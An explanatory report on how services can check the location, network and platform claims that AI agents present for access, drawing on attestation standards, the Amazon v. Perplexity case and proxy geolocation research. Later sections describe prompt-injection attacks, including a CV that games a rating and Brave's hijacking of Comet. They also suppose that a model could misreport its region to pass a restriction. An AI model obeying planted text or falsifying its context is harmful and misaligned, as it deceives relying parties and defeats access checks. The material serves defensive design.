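# Verifying context claims made by AI agents to obtain permissions

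## What context claims are and how permissions come to depend on them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person or organisation, such as answering mail, filing expenses or moving records between databases. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and controls the machine or account it runs on. Many of an agent's actions are requests to a service that belongs to someone else. That service, called the relying party, relies on information it did not produce to decide whether to permit them.

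A context claim is a statement about the circumstances of a request, where a permission depends on those circumstances. For example, a service may permit an action only from a certain country, over a certain network, or from a certain kind of machine. The claim often comes from the agent or its operator, who want the permission and can make a false claim as easily as a true one.

Suppose a company keeps its staff records with an online payroll service. Its finance department runs an agent that asks the service, at the end of each month, to export the payroll file, which contains every employee's name, salary and bank account. The company allows this only if the request comes from inside the European Union, over the company's own network, and from a machine its IT department manages. It wants the file to stay in the EU for data-protection reasons, to cross only a network it monitors, and to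 be stored on a disk it can encrypt and wipe. In this example, the finance department is the operator and the payroll service is the relying party.

### Rules that test facts about the request

The oldest way to control access is a list. The owner of a file writes down who may open it, and anyone who presents a matching credential gets in. Role-based access control replaces the names with roles, so that every payroll clerk has the same privileges. Both methods make most of the access decision before any request arrives. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes problems with both. Owners forget to remove people from lists, so privileges accumulate. Roles are poorly suited to decisions that depend on several factors at once. The guide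 gives the example of a medical record that a person may open only from a certain place and only after recent privacy training. An administrator who tries to express this in roles ends up creating a narrow new role for each combination of factors.

Attribute-based access control makes the decision when the request comes in. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: finance". The access mechanism collects the attributes of the requester and of the thing requested, adds what Hu and colleagues call environment conditions (time, location, current threat level), and applies a rule to the lot. The requester need not be human: the guide allows for a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, that acts for a person or organisation. In plain pseudocode, the payroll rule looks like this:

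```
permit export of payroll_file if
    requester         is  the finance department's agent
    and location      is  in the EU
    and network       is  the company network
    and machine       is  managed by company IT
otherwise refuse
```

Only the first test concerns who is asking. The same agent with the same credential gets the file when it uses an office machine in Lyon on Monday and is refused when it uses an unmanaged laptop on Tuesday, without anyone editing an access list.

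Hu and colleagues define environment conditions as detectable and independent of the requester. The time of day fits that definition well, since the payroll service has its own clock. The other conditions fit it poorly when the requester is an agent, because the operator chooses the data centre, the network and the machine, and often the operator's software also reports them. Most of the difficulty with context claims arises because the rule treats a value supplied by an interested party as a fact about the world.

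The gap is easy to overlook because the usual architecture splits the work between two components. A policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource and allows or blocks each request. A policy decision point holds the rules and returns a yes or a no. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation specification, defines a common format for the messages between them. Each query names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add a context. The specification's examples of context include the time and location of the request. Many decision points keep no records of their own and rely on the enforcement point to supply every relevant attribute, including the IP address and device identifier. The decision point that applies the payroll rule therefore has no contact with the agent. It only compares strings, so the location test passes if something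 upstream wrote "EU" into the location field.

### Why agents make more decisions depend on context

When its users are human staff, a service knows them before they do any work and can attach most permissions to their accounts. A July 2026 essay, *The Shape of Context in Agentic Authorization*, explains why identity is less useful for authorising agents. A service often cannot know which agent will arrive in the next minute or for whom it will act, and the agent may be a few minutes old, created for one task and deleted afterwards. The service must then rely on the authority and context that come with the request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agent permissions, accordingly lists contextual authorisation among its requirements, with network location and request time as examples.

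The payroll case is easier because the company can register its own agent in advance, and commercial products already support rules much like the company's. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* explains how administrators can control what agents access inside an organisation. If an agent has its own user account, like an employee, an administrator can restrict which operating systems it uses, limit it to specific approved devices, and require a compliant network or a compliant managed machine. Several of these options were still in preview in the mid-2026 documentation. If an agent signs in with only an agent identity, the administrator can do nothing except block it based on a risk score.

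Microsoft's guide also shows that such a rule depends on the signal being available. The network signal comes from client software on the endpoint, meaning the laptop or virtual desktop where the agent runs. An agent that runs directly in a cloud service has no such client and no device to inspect, so Microsoft warns that a rule requiring a compliant device would block it permanently. The guide recommends limiting the rule to sessions that start from an endpoint. This prevents accidental blocking, but the device requirement then doesn't restrict cloud-run agents, and an administrator who wants to protect the payroll file needs another rule for them.

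### Location, network and platform

There are three types of context claims about agents. Location claims are about where the agent runs, such as "this request comes from inside the EU" or "this agent runs in the operator's Frankfurt data centre". Network claims are about the connection, such as "this traffic comes from the company network" or "this traffic went through the company's security gateway". Platform claims are about the hardware, operating system and client software, such as "the IT department manages this machine" or "this client is an unmodified copy of the current release".

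The families are easy to confuse, and a rule that treats a claim from one as proof of a claim from another will produce wrong decisions. A company's network may span a dozen countries, in which case a true network claim does not establish location. Similarly, a managed laptop remains managed in an airport lounge, so its managed status does not show where it is.

"Where the agent runs" is ambiguous in a way that a human user's location is not. The AI model may run in a provider's data centre in one country while the program that calls the payroll service runs on a desktop in another. The payroll rule concerns the location of the machine that sends the request and receives the file. A company that also cares where the model provider processes the salary data needs a separate condition.

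### Who is asking, whether the claim is true, and what the rule allows

When the request arrives, the payroll service has to determine who holds the credential, whether the context claims are true, and what the rule allows that kind of requester to do in that context. These are separate questions that need different tools, but people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Authentication deals with the credential. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from authorisation, the decision to permit or deny, and note that attribute-based control can even operate without identifying the requester. A bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it, can confirm that a system has access to a resource, but *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) observes that it gives little information about whether a specific action is appropriate in its business context.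 *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar observation about workload identity, which certifies a particular running process. The certificate shows that a trusted process is connecting but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Credentials often don't reliably identify the agent either. *AI Identity* cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared key identifies the caller to the payroll service only as some member of a group.

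In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) argues that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to establish that a concrete request is authorised. The paper's hypothesis is that authorisation can be expressed as one checkable relation, $R_{CVA}$, which binds together the agent, the specific request, the execution context and the fact that the request satisfies the policy. A proof can then accompany the request without exposing private attributes, and the binding stops anyone from pairing one agent's proof with another agent's request. However, the binding does not by itself establish that the context is true. A proof that "EU" satisfies the policy is valid even if the machine is outside the EU, unless something independent ties that value to the machine.

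An agent's identity and its context claims can be true or false independently. A thief with a stolen credential may be using a managed machine on the company network in the EU, in which case every context claim is true. Or the finance department's genuine agent may send a false location. The false location is hard to notice afterwards because the credential was valid, the rule gave the right output for its inputs, and the log records a properly authorised export.

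### Stated, observed and vouched-for signals

Whether a claim deserves belief depends a good deal on how it reached the relying party. The agent can state it, in a field of the request. The relying party can observe something for itself, such as the address from which the connection comes. Or a third party can vouch for it, usually by signing a statement that the relying party can check. For the payroll rule the possibilities look roughly like this:

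| Condition | The agent states | The payroll service observes | A third party vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | A region field in the request | The connection's source address, which a lookup database maps to a country | A cloud provider signs a statement of the region where the machine runs |
| Company network | A network name in the request | Whether the source address falls in the company's range | The company's gateway signs a statement about the connection |
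| Managed machine | A device name or software version | Very little, beyond some traits of how the client opens a connection | The company's device-management service confirms enrolment, or a verifier reports on the machine's state |

Real signals often mix these. The payroll service observes the source address but gets the country from someone else's database, so the location in that cell is part observation and part third-party data. The address also belongs to the machine that made the final connection, which may not be the one the agent runs on. Third parties differ in what they know. A cloud provider knows which of its buildings a server is in, but a vendor that merely repeats what the customer entered on a form doesn't, and its signature proves only who repeated the information.

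It helps if the value carries a record of its origin. A NIST internal report on attribute metadata describes a scheme for this, designed for attributes of individuals in online transactions but easy to apply to context claims. By SecurityWeek's account it has 15 elements, three of which cover provenance: the origin that issued the attribute, the provider that delivered it, and its pedigree, with values such as authoritative, derived or self-asserted. In those terms, a region field that the agent fills in is self-asserted, and a country looked up from an address is derived. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest a confidence score that combines the authority behind an attribute, its freshness and how often anyone validates it, and they allow the access decision to use the score. The pseudocode rule uses none of this information, so it treats a self-asserted "EU" the same as a signed one.

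### The parties to an attestation

The payroll service can observe almost nothing that would confirm a platform claim, so it needs evidence from another source, and the machine itself is best placed to supply it. Attestation is a signed report on a machine's hardware or software state that a remote party can check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word. The narrower sense has a settled vocabulary, set out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical specifications. RFC 9334 defines roles and messages and leaves the protocols to others. Its examples of data that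 an owner might release only to a machine in a known good state include employee payroll data.

Four of its roles matter here:

- The attester is the machine that has to prove something about itself, in this case the one on which the finance department's agent runs. It produces evidence, the raw signed measurements of its state.
- The verifier compares the evidence with known-good values and issues an attestation result, its own signed conclusion.
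- The relying party, the payroll service, applies its rule to that result.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the parts of the machine that measure and sign work as they should.

A machine that reports on itself, called an attester, can give more assurance than an agent that states its own location, because its claims are normally "not self-asserted", as Birkholz and colleagues write. One part of the machine, the attesting environment, measures another part, the target environment, and the design must prevent the target environment from falsifying claims about itself. The agent belongs in the target environment, though the measurements may not extend far enough up the software stack to cover it.

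The architecture also separates the verifier's policy for judging evidence from the relying party's policy for judging the verifier's results, and different organisations may write them. A verifier can correctly report that a machine runs a genuine copy of last year's operating system, and the payroll service can still refuse because its policy requires this year's.

The result can reach the payroll service in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and presents it to one or more relying parties, possibly some time later. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves the payroll service from calling the verifier for every request, but the result may describe the machine as it was an hour ago. The background-check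 model can expose sensitive details of the machine to the payroll service. In either model, the verifier may be unreachable, leaving the payroll service with no information about the machine, so the service also needs a policy for that case.

The payroll service still has to trust the verifier, and it expresses that trust by storing the verifier's public key. The verifier trusts the manufacturer in much the same way. Neither has to take the operator's word any longer. However, a manufacturer's endorsement covers every machine of a given model, whoever owns it, so it cannot establish that this one belongs to the company. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the endorsement. The owner can run its own endorser, which vouches only for the owner's devices, or the verifier can store the keys of those devices. Either way, a verifier can check the claim "managed by company IT", provided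 that the company keeps its register of devices up to date.

They justify the narrowing by noting that someone with physical possession of a device can mount attacks that a remote party cannot. A verifier may therefore reasonably trust a machine on its owner's premises and distrust the same model of machine in a stranger's hands. This matters for agents in particular because an agent's operator often has physical possession of the machine it runs on. For the payroll rule, even flawless evidence about the platform bears on only one context condition, since a record of the software a machine has loaded doesn't show which country the machine is in or which network it uses.

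## Finding which claims can be false and who would misstate them

The payroll rule tests three context conditions, and they don't all deserve the same amount of checking. Some values would be hard to falsify, while others come straight from the party that wants the file. A short inventory, made before anyone builds or buys a check, separates them:

1. List every context fact the rule uses.
2. Record who supplies each fact.
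3. Record who gains if it is false.
4. Record what independent trace it leaves, meaning a record that the supplier of the fact does not control.

### The claims behind the payroll rule

Making the list takes longer than expected because a rule usually depends on more facts than it mentions. A rule that requires "location is in the EU" might check a region field in the request, a country looked up from the source address, or one with the other as a fallback. The administrator has to trace which inputs the rule uses and what happens when a field is empty. If a developer set an empty region field to default to "EU", the rule will be satisfied even when nobody has claimed a location.

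The payroll rule also depends on an unstated assumption that the salary file will stay on the machine that requests it. The company wants the file to stay in the EU, but the rule checks only where the machine is at the time of the request.

The supplier of a fact is whoever first produced the value, even if another system delivered it. If the operator's software puts a device name in each request and the payroll service's gateway copies that name into a log, the operator's software is still the supplier.

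Ordinary employees, as well as criminals, can gain from a false value. A payroll clerk who is visiting family in Toronto at the end of the month has a deadline and a reason to want the request to appear to come from Europe. A thief with the agent's credential also has a reason to want this. The inventory should include both people, because the clerk can configure the agent, while the thief may have only the credential.

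A trace is independent only if the claim's supplier can't write to it. If the same software filled in two fields of a request, one can't be used to check the other, even if they agree.

For the payroll example, the finished table looks something like this:

| Fact the rule uses | Who supplies it | Who gains if it is false | Independent trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region field reads "EU" | The operator's software | Staff working outside the EU; a thief with the credential | The source address in the payroll service's log; a cloud provider's records, if the machine is rented |
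| The source address belongs to an EU country | The payroll service observes the address; a lookup database supplies the country | The same people | The records of the network that assigned the address |
| The source address is in the company's range | The payroll service observes the address; the company supplies the range | Staff or intruders who send traffic through the company network from elsewhere | The company gateway's log of which device opened the connection |
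| The machine is managed by company IT | The operator's software, if the request only carries a device name | Staff with a laptop that IT hasn't enrolled; a thief | The IT department's device register |
| The file stays on the machine that asked for it | Nobody; the rule assumes it | Anyone who wants a copy elsewhere | The managed machine's own logs, if IT collects them |

The rows to worry about are those in which the supplier of a claim would gain from misstating it. The region field is one, but the payroll service can easily compare it with the source address. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. The device name is harder to verify. A check against the IT register can confirm that a laptop of that name exists, but anyone who knows the name can send it, so a match does not prove that the request came from that laptop. The last row needs a different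 remedy, because no check at the time of the request can establish what happens to the file afterwards.

### Four sources of a false value

A false value can enter the table in four ways:

- The operator misstates the fact deliberately.
- The agent misreports its own surroundings, without the operator intending it.
- The agent repeats a false statement from text it has read.
- Someone makes an honest error, for example by forgetting that a VPN is on or by relying on an out-of-date address record.

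The payroll service may receive the same false "EU" in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A contract with penalties may deter an operator from misstating the region, but it won't correct a stale database. Preventing the AI model from setting the region field stops it from inventing or copying a value, but an operator can still configure a false one.

### A disputed browser string: Amazon v. Perplexity

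Deliberate misstatement can be hard to establish even when both sides agree on most of the facts. The fullest public record of such a dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court filing in support of Perplexity, describes three components. An ordinary browser runs on the user's computer and is the only component that contacts Amazon. The Assistant works inside that browser. AI systems on Perplexity's servers process the user's instructions and information about the page, then decide what the Assistant should do next.

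A browser identifies itself to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and usually the operating system. In this case, Amazon is the relying party and the string is a platform claim. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf on 31 October 2025 that Perplexity was disguising Comet as Google Chrome, although Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves. According to the letter, Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

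Amazon sued on 4 November. In its complaint, quoted by PPC Land (2026), Amazon alleged that the agent "transmits the same 'user-agent' string that is used by Google Chrome" and so appears to be a human customer. Amazon added that other browsers with AI agents use distinct identifiers.

Perplexity did not deny that the strings were alike. In its appeal brief of April 2026, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it argued that Comet sends substantially the same string as other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, such as Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera. It also argued that no law requires it to use any particular string, and that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind Amazon's customers and not Perplexity. "Substantially the same" allows a small difference, and a few characters naming the product would have been enough for Amazon.

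Browsers have an innocent reason to copy each other's user-agent strings. Many websites read the string and turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, often wrongly. As Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, browser makers responded by putting their competitors' names in their own strings. Chrome's contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Vivaldi, another Chromium browser, mostly sends Chrome's exact string, and Brave often does something similar.

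The string in this case named the wrong product but was roughly right about the underlying engine. It did not indicate whether a person or an agent was clicking, which was what Amazon most wanted to know. Amazon had been inferring from "Chrome" that the customer was human, and that inference would have failed with any agent that operates an ordinary copy of Chrome.

Both companies had money at stake, and the third column of the table should record such interests. The Assistant is Comet's main selling point, so Perplexity gains if Amazon can't single it out. Perplexity's brief claimed that Amazon wanted the identification so it could block the Assistant and keep shoppers looking at advertisements. Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's stated reasons were security and the quality of the shopping experience, and these could be sincere even if it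 also had a commercial motive.

Amazon detected the agent despite the string, but the district court accepted that this took employees "numerous hours" of work on tools to detect and block it. The court put the cost at well over $5,000, the minimum loss for a claim under the statute Amazon relied on.

### What the courts decided

That statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. Amazon also sued under California's equivalent law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. According to PPC Land, she found that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in those parts of the site and ordered it to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way. The Ninth Circuit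 Court of Appeals put the injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judges found that Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers, since only the browser on the user's computer does. They also found that Perplexity doesn't use the Assistant as a tool to access those servers, because the user is the one who gains access, with the Assistant's help. Nor could the Assistant itself be the intruder, because the CFAA covers access by a person and the Assistant is a tool. The court added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so ambiguity counts against liability, and that Amazon's reading might make ordinary users criminals.

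The holding is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service with its users. Because the decision depended on who had "accessed" the computers, the court did not need to decide whether the browser string was false or whether an agent must identify itself as one. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a court might well rule differently on a product whose servers contact the website directly.

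On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court, according to the legal information site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues, and Amazon has amended it. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a hearing on 20 November at which the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

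### Who supplied the string

The operator in this case is the Amazon customer who installed Comet, but Perplexity chose the browser string, and the customer has probably never seen it. Listing only "the operator's software" in the "who supplies it" column would omit Perplexity's role, so the developer is worth recording separately wherever it sets the value.

This distinction affects who answers for a false claim. If it is the user who accesses Amazon, then Amazon's terms bind the user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against these users after the ruling. He sees bad outcomes either way. People might incur serious liability because they didn't research the terms of every site they visit, or sites might lose the ability to enforce clear and reasonable wishes.

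Educated Guesswork doubts that the technical facts support a clean line between user and developer. Amazon's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user could not be acting alone. The blog replies that this is only a result of where Perplexity runs its model. Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside the browser so that the agent worked without that connection, and Amazon would object just as much. But traffic from a user's machine doesn't prove that the user directed it either, because Perplexity can update the browser remotely, and nothing in principle prevents a vendor from sending a browser commands that the user never asked for. (The blog does not suggest that Perplexity does this.)

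A prior question is whether the relying party is entitled to a true answer at all. Educated Guesswork argues that users should be free to choose their own software, and that Amazon's reasoning would also allow a site to forbid ad blockers and sue a browser maker that didn't disclose one. This objection is serious on the open web, where the site and the user have different interests and the user owns the computer. It is much weaker in the payroll case. The company wrote the rule, owns the salary data and employs the people who run the agent, so nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding the agent from it.

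### Rules that depend on a browser string anyway

After the ruling, Ropes & Gray advised businesses to strengthen their technical defences with measures including bot detection, rate limits and "user-agent requirements". A user-agent requirement identifies only the clients whose developers choose to comply, because the evidence of compliance is a string that the client itself supplies.

Commercial access systems have the same limitation. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the device-platform condition in Conditional Access identifies the operating system from information the device provides, such as user-agent strings, and that this information isn't verified because the strings can be modified. Microsoft recommends using the condition together with the compliance policies of Intune, its device-management service, or as part of a rule that blocks access.

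Unverified, self-asserted values are safer to use for blocking requests than for permitting them. Suppose the payroll service refuses any request whose string names an unsupported operating system. A false string avoids that refusal, but the request still has to pass the other tests. If the service instead permits any request whose string reads "Windows", a false string is enough to obtain the file.

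The same documentation describes a stronger signal. On iOS, Android and macOS, Microsoft identifies a registered device by a client certificate that it issues at registration. This makes a "registered devices only" rule harder to satisfy falsely than a "Windows only" rule, which accepts a line of text that any client can send, though administrators may think the two rules are similar.

### Misstated networks and locations

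Some people misstate their location or network to get access they would otherwise be denied. Customers in a country where a service is blocked have a motive to appear to be elsewhere, and people who run automated traffic from data centres have a motive to appear to be on a home connection if the service blocks such traffic. They usually use a proxy, an intermediate machine whose address appears to the service in place of their own.

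Educated Guesswork describes lawsuits by Google and Reddit against SerpApi, a company that sells automated retrieval of search results. The complaints allege that SerpApi uses proxies and false browser strings to make its requests look like those of ordinary users. They concern bulk retrieval by the company itself, whereas Comet fetches pages for a logged-in user. If the allegations are true, the same request contains a false platform claim and a misleading network address. A relying party that treats the two as independent confirmation of each other would be making the mistake described above, since one party arranged both.

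The practice is also not new. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a firm whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. He calls the facts murky, but on his reading RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many of its own addresses so that fewer would be blocked. Much of what relying parties now face from agents is the same problem with more capable programs.

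### When the agent supplies the false value

Besides people and companies, an AI model can also supply a false value, without anyone intending it to. A model can't directly perceive the machine it runs on. It can report on its surroundings only from the text it receives and the tools provided by its harness, the program that passes it instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. If a form has a required "region" field and the harness hasn't supplied a region, the model may well fill in a plausible one.

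A more worrying possibility is that a model would misreport its location, network or platform to get past a restriction. No documented case has turned up. The Comet dispute is not one, since Amazon alleges that Perplexity configured the string, and the model had no part in choosing it. Educated Guesswork remarks that a browsing agent may claim to be human in some settings, such as the tests websites use to keep out bots. The blog offers this only as a possibility, and it would be a false claim about identity rather than about where or on what the agent runs.

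The absence of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Few relying parties would notice, and one that did would usually see only the false field, which looks the same whether the operator configured it or the model made it up. To tell which happened, an investigator needs a record from inside the operator's system of what information the harness had about the machine, what it passed to the model, and what the model put in the request. If the harness had "Canada" and the request contained "EU", the value changed in the model's output. If the harness already had "EU", the error came from the configuration or from whatever the harness read it from.

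An operator can remove most of this problem by having the harness fill in context fields instead of the model. The harness can read the region from the machine's settings or the cloud provider and attach it to the request after the model has finished. The relying party must still trust the operator to report the value correctly, but the value no longer depends on what the model generates.

### When the agent repeats something it read

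An agent that reads documents, emails and web pages can pick up a false statement about its own circumstances and pass it on, even if nobody meant to deceive it. Suppose the finance department's shared folder contains two-year-old instructions saying that the payroll export "runs from the Frankfurt office", but the company has since moved the job to a machine in Toronto. The agent reads the instructions and enters "EU" in a form's region field.

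Someone can also plant the statement through prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads as data works as an instruction. Educated Guesswork explains that this happens because a model receives its user's request and the material to process as a single stream of text and doesn't reliably separate them. In the blog's example, an employer asks a model to rate a job candidate, the candidate's CV opens with words that complete the request in the candidate's favour, and the model rates the candidate ten out of ten. The defences proposed so far are incomplete, and telling the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't work well.

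Comet was vulnerable to this too. The makers of the Brave browser demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing planted text. The attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from their Gmail. The attack did much more than alter a region field, but it shows that a stranger's text can determine what an agent sends to other services, and a context field is one of the things an agent sends.

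Whoever plants the text also belongs in the "who gains" column. That person needs neither the agent's credential nor control of its machine, only a way to get text in front of the agent, and an agent that handles a finance department's mail reads a lot of text from strangers. The independent traces stay intact, though. Planted text can change what the agent writes about its location, but it can't by itself change the record of the address the request came from.

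### Honest error

Context is often false without anyone meaning to misstate it. If a clerk in Lyon works over a VPN that routes her traffic through the company's New York office, her request reaches the payroll service from an American address, and the service refuses it even though it complies with the rule. Her colleague in New York may connect through the Lyon exit and get the file. Records can also be out of date. An IP address can move to a network in another country while the lookup database still holds the old entry, and an IT register can list a laptop that someone wiped and sold months ago.

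The check itself can also cause errors. Microsoft notes that its device check fails if the browser runs in private mode or has cookies disabled. A properly managed laptop then looks unmanaged. Email clients that use legacy sign-in methods don't pass on device information, so a rule that requires a compliant device blocks them even when the device is compliant.

These mistakes affect how the payroll service should handle a mismatch. If most disagreements between the region field and the source address come from VPNs, treating each one as attempted fraud will mostly punish the company's own staff, and the administrators will soon be under pressure to turn the check off. Running the comparison for a month without enforcing it is worthwhile because it would show how often honest requests produce a mismatch. Errors that wrongly refuse a request tend to surface quickly because somebody complains.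 The New York colleague who got the file has no reason to complain, so that error will go unnoticed unless someone compares the records.

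## Checking location and network claims from outside the agent

To catch an error like the New York colleague's, the payroll service needs a measurement that neither the agent nor its operator supplied. The cheapest is a database lookup, and the most expensive needs special satellite receivers. Each locates something different, such as a network address, a phone or an antenna, so an accurate result can still mislead the payroll service about where the agent is.

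### Source addresses and location databases

When a machine opens a connection to the payroll service, it gives a source address, and the service sends its replies there. If the address were false, the replies would go elsewhere and the connection would never open, so the service can be fairly confident that the address belongs to a machine taking part in the connection.

The country is less certain, because it comes from a database that maps ranges of addresses to places. Suppliers build these databases from registration records, information from network operators and sometimes their own measurements. A registration record shows who holds a block of addresses, but a Paris company may use some of its block in Montreal. Network operators can also publish the locations of their own addresses, in a file format that Kline and colleagues defined in RFC 8805 (2020). An ordinary internet provider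 knows where its equipment is and has little reason to misstate it, but a company that sells its customers an apparent location does. If a database copies that company's file, the self-asserted location will look like a derived one.

Databases generally identify countries more accurately than cities, which suits the payroll rule. But a database can place an address in the correct country while its user is in another. Mobile networks commonly carry a roaming customer's traffic back to the home operator before it reaches the internet. If the clerk visiting Toronto connects her laptop through her French phone, her request arrives from a French address, although she isn't using a VPN or trying to mislead anyone.

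The payroll service can also get the source address wrong. Large services usually put a load balancer in front of their servers, and it passes on the original source address in a header, a labelled line of text attached to the request. A client can write that header too, so unless the load balancer discards the client's version, the location test may use an address the client chose. The service's engineers can fix this, and they should do so before paying for a better database.

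### What a round trip proves about distance

The next cheapest check measures how long a machine takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the payroll service sends a challenge and the answer arrives $t$ milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance $d$ twice, so

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ km}.$$

A 12 ms round trip puts the responder within 1,200 km. Cables take detours and machines need time to respond, so the true distance is usually much shorter.

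Suppose the payroll service measures from Frankfurt. London, about 640 km away, and Zurich, about 300 km away, are both well inside the circle but outside the EU. A 12 ms answer therefore can't establish that the responder is in the EU. It does rule out Toronto, about 6,300 km away, because a signal in fibre would need at least 63 ms for the round trip.

A shorter delay would be enough in some places. A 2 ms round trip puts the responder within 200 km of Frankfurt, and that whole area is in the EU. But the company's office machine in Lyon is about 560 km away and could never reply in less than 5.6 ms. Moving the measuring server to Lyon doesn't help much, because Geneva is only about 110 km from there. To exclude Geneva, the reply would have to arrive in under about 1.1 ms, and an ordinary broadband line can add that much delay by itself.

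Measurements from servers in several cities each give a circle, and the responder must lie where all the circles overlap. This technique, called active geolocation, narrows the area, though circles still match national borders poorly. Some methods shrink the circles by assuming a more typical speed for internet routes. At 133 km per millisecond, for example, a 12 ms round trip gives a radius of 800 km. This is an estimate, and a responder on an unusually direct route could be outside the circle. The limit of 200 km per millisecond can also fail, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A bound that holds for every kind of link would be 1,800 km for the same round trip.

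A machine being tested can wait before it answers, which makes it look further away, but it can't answer a challenge before it arrives if the challenge contains a nonce, a fresh random number the machine couldn't have predicted. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the responder is near, while a long one is weak evidence of anything, since the cause may be distance, a congested line, a slow laptop or a deliberate pause. The payroll service would be wrong to conclude from an 80 ms answer that the machine is in Canada.

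### Which machine answered

The round-trip time limits how far away the responding machine can be, but that machine may be a proxy. If a proxy in Frankfurt accepts the connection, a 1 ms round trip correctly shows that the proxy is close to the measuring server but gives no information about where the agent is.

Whether the delay in opening a connection covers the whole route to the agent depends on the type of intermediary. A VPN normally forwards individual packets, so the agent's own machine completes the opening exchange, or handshake, and the delay includes the hidden part of the route. A proxy typically opens a second connection to the payroll service, so that handshake ends at the proxy and its delay leaves out the hidden part. Encryption adds another handshake, which often passes through the proxy and ends at the agent's machine. *BADPASS* (Chiapponi, Dacier, Thonnard and colleagues,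 2022) proposed comparing the two delays to detect proxies.

If an agent in Toronto sends its request through a proxy in Lyon, the connection handshake might take 12 ms. The encryption handshake must also cross the Atlantic and return, which adds at least 63 ms. A gap that large suggests an intermediary, but a gap of a few milliseconds could come from a slow machine doing the cryptography.

The comparison fails if the intermediary also handles the encryption, because it then answers both handshakes and no gap appears, even if the agent is far away. Company security gateways often do this to inspect traffic. A large gap also doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Attestation has a related weakness, because one machine can forward a check to another.

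### VPN exits and residential proxies

Active geolocation has shown how often an intermediary's advertised location is wrong. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho, Christin and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,269 servers from seven commercial proxy services, which claimed the servers were spread over 222 countries and territories. The researchers timed messages between the servers and machines in known places to work out where each server could be. Because many of the servers didn't answer direct probes, the researchers sent messages through them and subtracted the travel time between their own machine and the server.

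About a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, the UK and the US. Location databases tended to match the advertised locations. A request to the payroll service could therefore come from an address listed under an EU country when the exit server is in the UK.

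The study is eight years old, but newer measurements show a similar problem. In 2025, IPinfo, a company that sells location data, reported on about 150,000 exit addresses from 20 popular VPN services. Its measurements showed that 17 of the services had traffic leaving from a different country than the one they claimed. At least one service claimed an exit in each of 38 countries where IPinfo found none. IPinfo has an interest in this finding because it competes with the databases that such results discredit, but its method and result are close to those of Weinberg and colleagues.

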